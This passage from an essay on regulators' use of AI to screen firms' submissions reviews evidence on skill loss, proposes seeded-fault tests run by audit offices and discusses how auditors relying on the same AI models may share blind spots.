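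Evidence on programmers mostly concerns learning. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI understood concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and weren't significantly faster. The study is most relevant to newly hired examiners, like the inspectorate's two inspectors who have never judged a file without a summary. We can infer little from it about someone who learned the job ten years before the AI arrived.

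Recruiters judge applications much as supervisors judge firms' submissions. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared they could no longer do parts of the job without AI. They may have lost the ability or only their confidence, and a seeded test without AI would show which.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people worked on logic puzzles with a simulated assistant and then without it. Those who had asked for help did worse afterwards, but how much they had kept reasoning for themselves mattered more than how often they had asked. This suggests that having examiners write down their own view before consulting the AI might preserve some skill. Doing so takes little effort, though a short session of puzzles is very different from bank supervision.

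### Who should run the tests

A regulator's internal audit team can run most of these tests because it has access to confidential files and knows what a realistic fault looks like. But it reports to managers who may have bought the AI and promised savings from it. Neither those managers nor the AI's supplier should choose the faults, set the minimum catch rate or decide whether to publish the score.

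National audit offices are better placed to be independent, and several have addressed AI. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) tells public bodies' audit committees what to consider when overseeing AI projects. In *The NAO's AI Strategy*, the office later promised independent assurance over the use of AI. Ontario's auditor general has examined how the province approves and monitors its staff's use of AI, according to *Auditor General's Report on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

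The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, reviewed the White House budget office's AI guidance. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges and left unclear how agencies should evaluate and audit AI that handles sensitive data.

The closest case to regulatory screening is a review by the inspector general who oversees the US tax service, which covered five AI tools that help choose which work the service takes on. According to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026), two had no documented impact assessment. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* adds that four had no records of testing, although staff said they had checked the data. Without records, an outsider can't tell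 whether they did.

These audits mainly examine policies and paperwork, but Canada's auditor general scored the answers taxpayers received. Castanet's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* reports that human agents accurately answered fewer than one in five callers who asked about personal income tax, while a simple scripted chatbot answered accurately about a third of the time. An audit office can evidently measure performance, and it should measure people as well as machines. A regulator that gave such a task back to people without retraining them might make the service worse.

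Legislatures can demand answers but rarely have the staff to plant faults in a regulator's files. Their requests can still be effective, as when Sander Levin's led to a review of Michigan's fraud decisions. A parliamentary committee could require each regulator to publish its seeded-test score every year, with the number of faults and the interval, and have the audit office check a few of the tests. It would also need to make sure that regulators don't lose funding for honestly reporting a bad score, or they will plant easier faults the following year.

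### When the auditors use AI too

Audit offices have the same reasons to use AI as everyone else. *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit* (Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues, 2026) says that the Netherlands Court of Audit "relied heavily on AI" to find overlaps between energy-saving subsidies and legal obligations. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the inspector general's office at the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents and inspectors' physical observations.

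AI may write a firm's report, screen it for the regulator and then help audit that screening. Somebody could check the auditor's AI, but probably with more AI. People have long asked who audits the auditors, but in the past each new layer of auditing at least brought in different people. Ghanem points out that two organisations with separate managers, budgets and technical staff can still share blind spots because they license the same model.

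He proposes a way to measure this for software, which an audit office could adapt. The method needs two sets of faulty files, one with faults that people planted independently of any model, and one with real faults that the regulator's AI missed and blind second reviews later uncovered. If the auditor's model misses 10% of the planted faults but 30% of the faults the regulator's AI missed, it is three times as likely to miss a fault from the second set as one from the first. A ratio near one would mean the auditor's model adds a fairly independent check. The planted faults have to be about as hard to detect as the real ones, or the ratio will partly measure the difference in difficulty. The office should also repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

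People can end the regress by checking a sample by hand. Suppose auditors draw 60 closed files themselves, read the originals without AI and telephone some of the people involved. At four hours a file, this takes one auditor six to seven weeks. If they find no serious fault, the share of seriously faulty files is probably below 5%. A hand-checked sample can therefore expose a bad screening system, and it gives the auditors regular practice at reading files unaided. But it is far too rough to detect the one missed case in 940 from the screening example, so it can't certify that a system is good.

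The auditors' skill needs testing too. An audit office from another country could plant faults for them to find, and the two offices could swap roles the following year, which would be peer review in Sabel and Zeitlin's sense.
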